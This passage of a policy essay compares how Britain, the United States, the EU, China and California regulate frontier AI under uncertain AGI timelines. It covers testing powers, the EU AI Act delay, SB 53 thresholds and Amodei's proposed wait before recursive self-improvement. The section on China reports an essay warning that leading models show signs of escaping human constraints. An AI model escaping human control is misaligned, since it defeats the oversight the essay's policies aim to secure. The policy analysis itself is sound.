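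Giving the institute a legal right to test models would do little harm if AI progress turned out to be slow. A power to stop development could do more harm if officials used it badly, but they would not have to use it. Parliament can grant either power in advance and require separate evidence before anyone stops development.

### Acceleration with voluntary checks

American policy went in nearly the opposite direction. President Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan described a race the United States had to win, and called for fewer rules and faster construction of data centers. In 2026 he rejected calls to slow development. On September 29 he signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" in official use, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced "The Era of Super Intelligence".

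The new name does not show that the White House shares the shortest timelines, because it comes with no test that AI must pass and no probability. The action plan's main argument was about competition with China, which can justify hurrying on many different timelines. There was some evidence that China was a rival. The Government Office for Science writes that the Chinese company DeepSeek ended America's uncontested lead in January 2025, and that China has since led in models anyone can download.

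The administration gave some attention to safety. In its action plan, it directed a federal center to examine advanced models for national security risks, and companies take part in the tests by agreement. A September 2026 accord with the companies also relied on their cooperation. Burnham attributed the word "guardrails" to Trump.

If AI advances as slowly as the skeptics expect, relying on voluntary checks would do little harm. Companies avoid paperwork, and Congress can write rules later with more evidence. The main waste would be data centers that nobody needs, and private investors would bear most of that loss.

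The arrangement is weakest if the shorter timelines are right. A company can easily accept a test when a bad result would delay it by a few weeks. If its next model might put it permanently ahead of its competitors, it has much more to lose from a bad result, and that is when the public most needs the test. The least careful company can also decline to take part.

A president can reverse an order in a day, but some of the policy's results are harder to reverse. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, and a country that has told its companies to race may find it hard to persuade China that it now wants to slow down. The difficulty of undoing a release is a reason to treat powerful downloadable models separately from the rest of the policy, as the British committee proposed when it asked for stronger safeguards on irreversible releases.

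### Europe waits for its standards

The EU postponed rules for a different reason. Its AI Act puts strict duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, judging who can repay a loan and grading students. Developers must manage risks, keep records and make sure a person can oversee the system. Most of these duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices were to follow a year later. An amendment that took effect six days before the first deadline moved the first date to December 2, 2027, and the second to August 2, 2028.

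The European Commission gave practical reasons when it proposed the delay in November 2025. The organizations writing the technical standards were late, and many member states had not set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Without standards, companies would have had to guess what "accurate" or "robust" meant and pay lawyers to defend the guess, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones.

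None of these reasons for the delay depends on when AGI will arrive. They would have been equally good whether AI had approached human reasoning in 2026, as the Commission's president had predicted, or had stopped progressing, so the delay is not evidence that European officials had come to expect slower progress.

The amendment will leave people whom a faulty program turns down for a job or a loan with weaker legal protection for 16 more months. That harm comes from AI already in use, and it will grow if employers and banks adopt AI faster than lawmakers expected. Civil-society groups also saw the amendment as a retreat under pressure from industry, since companies that had prepared on time gained nothing from it.

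The delay matters much less for the disagreement about superintelligence, because it does not cover the act's duties for developers of general-purpose models. Those duties began to apply in August 2025 and include managing serious risks from the most powerful models. Someone who thinks AI could escape human control by 2028 has more reason to worry about how well the EU enforces them than about the rules for software used in hiring.

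The Commission had first proposed that the duties start six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than December 2027. This trigger depended on regulators' progress rather than on progress in AI. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead so that companies would know when to be ready. If the standards are late again, the duties will start before the standards are ready unless the EU amends the law a second time.

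### China plans a law and publishes a warning

China's economic planning agency announced on November 3, 2026, that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering an AI system from design to retirement. The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay warning that leading models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of AI improving itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the warning the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative publication.

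Party journals publish such claims deliberately, but the purpose can be to prepare officials for a new policy, signal interest in negotiations or let one side of an internal debate make its case. The essay's publication does not show which timeline Chinese leaders believe, or that the essay influenced the plan for a law.

Other Chinese policies favor rapid adoption. In August 2025 the government set a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A government can promote the widespread use of AI and still fear that a system will escape control, just as it can build nuclear power plants and still fear a meltdown.

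China can also tighten its rules without a new law. Since 2023, companies offering chatbots to the Chinese public have had to register them and pass a security assessment. Regulators can quickly change what the assessment covers, though this leaves companies unsure what next year's rules will be. But the rules apply mainly to public services, and the loss of control that the essay describes could begin with a model used only inside a company.

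For other governments, the essay is most relevant to the assumption among American opponents of a slowdown that China would carry on regardless. One essay is weak evidence against that assumption, but testing it would take only some diplomacy. In 1949 nobody put Fermi and Rabi's proposal on the hydrogen bomb to Moscow. Burnham's G20 meetings would bring American and Chinese officials together in any case.

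### California starts from the size of a model

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. The law covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish certain safety information when they release a new model of that size. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks. Such risks include an incident in which AI contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

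Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report such dangers and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. The largest companies must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, which might be the first to speed up AI research.

The duties in SB 53 begin when someone trains a large enough model, so they don't depend on a forecast of when AGI will arrive. If large models turn out to be harmless, the companies will have lost some staff time on reports. The revenue limit also partly addresses David Sacks's complaint about fixed costs, since a startup earning $20 million is exempt from the most demanding duties.

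The number of calculations is easy to check but only roughly related to what a model can do. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, an ability that needed 10²⁶ calculations in 2025 would need about a ninth as many in 2027, well below the law's threshold. To address this problem, the law requires a state agency to review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, though the legislature still has to act on them.

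Other triggers depend directly on what a model can do. Several AI companies have promised stronger safeguards once a model could, for example, substantially help someone make a biological weapon. In May 2025 Anthropic applied such safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because the company could not rule out that the model had reached that level. This was reasonable given the unclear test, because leaving out needed safeguards could do far more harm than adding unneeded ones.

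Such thresholds depend on good tests, and the Government Office for Science expects performance and safety to become harder to evaluate as AI improves. Testing errors matter more when progress is faster. If time horizons double every four months, a test that detects only half of a model's horizon will set off the trigger four months late.

SB 53 may also be politically vulnerable. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that companies should not face 50 different sets of rules. That concern is fair for some state laws but less persuasive against duties to publish a plan and report accidents, which a company could largely meet with the same documents in every state.

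### A wait before the next model

Dario Amodei proposed that the government slow AI companies down directly. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that companies should slow the growth of its abilities so that safety work could keep up. METR later estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, which gives some outside support to his claim that progress had sped up. In the second part of the essay, published in November, he proposed giving the government power to block risky training. He also wanted a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

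A short calculation shows how much such a wait would slow a company down. During the wait, its researchers can still use the old model. Call the wait *W*, the speed of research with the old model *a* and the speed with the new one *b*. The next model then arrives late by

*W* × (1 − *a* / *b*).

Suppose the wait is 75 days, the old model makes research 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it twice as fast. The wait then delays research by only 11 days. If the old model doubles the speed of research and the new one quadruples it, the delay is about 38 days.

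The rule therefore slows research only a little if forecasts of rapid self-improvement are wrong, because each new model would speed research up only slightly. It slows research more when AI is improving quickly, which is when people most need the time. A government could adopt the rule without deciding whether Ege Erdil or Daniel Kokotajlo is right. The calculation covers only research, and the company would also lose revenue if it had to delay the new model's release.

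It is less certain that the wait would do much good. Testers can use two or three months to look for dangerous behavior, but the AI Security Institute has no reliable proof that current safety methods will work on more powerful systems. If testers find a serious problem after 80 days and nobody knows how to fix it, the government needs the power to extend the wait, because otherwise companies could go ahead with a model that had failed testing.

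Lawmakers would also have to define "much stronger" and "help build". Researchers already use AI to write programs and run experiments, so a rule that covered every such use would interrupt ordinary work. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* examines how to tell routine AI development from true self-improvement, and how to decide which kinds need stronger safeguards. A company could release ten small improvements instead of one large one and never reach the limit. Lawmakers could prevent this by measuring each model against the last one that had completed the wait.

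Outsiders also could not easily see whether a company was complying, since the rule concerns what it does with an unreleased model. Embedded evaluators could check, but the companies admit them voluntarily. The rule would not bind foreign competitors. A delay of 11 days per model would hardly help them, but 38 days might, which is one reason Amodei's proposal would work better as part of an international agreement.

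### Which policies depend on the date

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how sensitive they are to AI timelines, which is useful for checking whether governments have started with the measures that don't require experts to agree.

| Kind of policy | Advice from Sarma and colleagues | Closest government measures since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing AI, tracking its progress, international forums | Start now on any timeline | Britain's AI Security Institute and G20 plan; California's incident reports |
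| Rules against the most serious security risks | Assume the shorter of the plausible timelines | EU duties for the most powerful models; voluntary tests in the United States and Britain |
| Help for workers who lose their jobs | Prepare early, because expanding it can take years | British scenarios for job losses |

Governments have done the most on the first kind of policy. Their spending on it is modest, but the main gap is in their legal powers. On security, relying on voluntary tests is hard to reconcile with assuming a short timeline. A government that planned for dangerous systems in 2027 or 2028 would want its access to models guaranteed by law by now, even if it thought those dates unlikely.

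Help for workers has received too little attention, given how long it takes to set up. Among the policies described here, the closest to such help are British efforts to study the problem. Britain has a Future of Work Unit and plans an AI Economics Institute, according to the Government Office for Science. Studying the problem first is sensible while AI's effect on employment remains small. But if the Transformation Economy scenario is right, large numbers of office workers will lose their jobs by 2030, and a program that takes three years to expand would come too late if the government waited for the losses to appear in unemployment figures.

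Britain's experience in 2026 partly supports Sarma and colleagues' observation that no single AI milestone has changed policy dramatically. By April the government knew that the institute had cut its estimate of how long AI's abilities take to double from eight months to four. It wrote to business leaders about this and recommended the same precautions as for ordinary cyberattacks, according to Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. Burnham drew his line in the sand seven months later, after warnings from company employees, talks with the companies and an attack on a ministry.

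The April advice was defensible, since ordinary security measures stop many AI-assisted attacks and one faster estimate might have been an error. But nobody had decided beforehand how to respond to a doubling time of four months, so the finding led only to a letter. The new cabinet committee could avoid this by naming a few measurements now, along with what each would make it reconsider. It would not need to promise any particular action.

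Choosing the measurements will be difficult. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the trigger could be AI doing more than half of AI research. A minister might think the leading companies have already reached that point when counting lines of code, but still have some way to go when counting the ideas behind the experiments.
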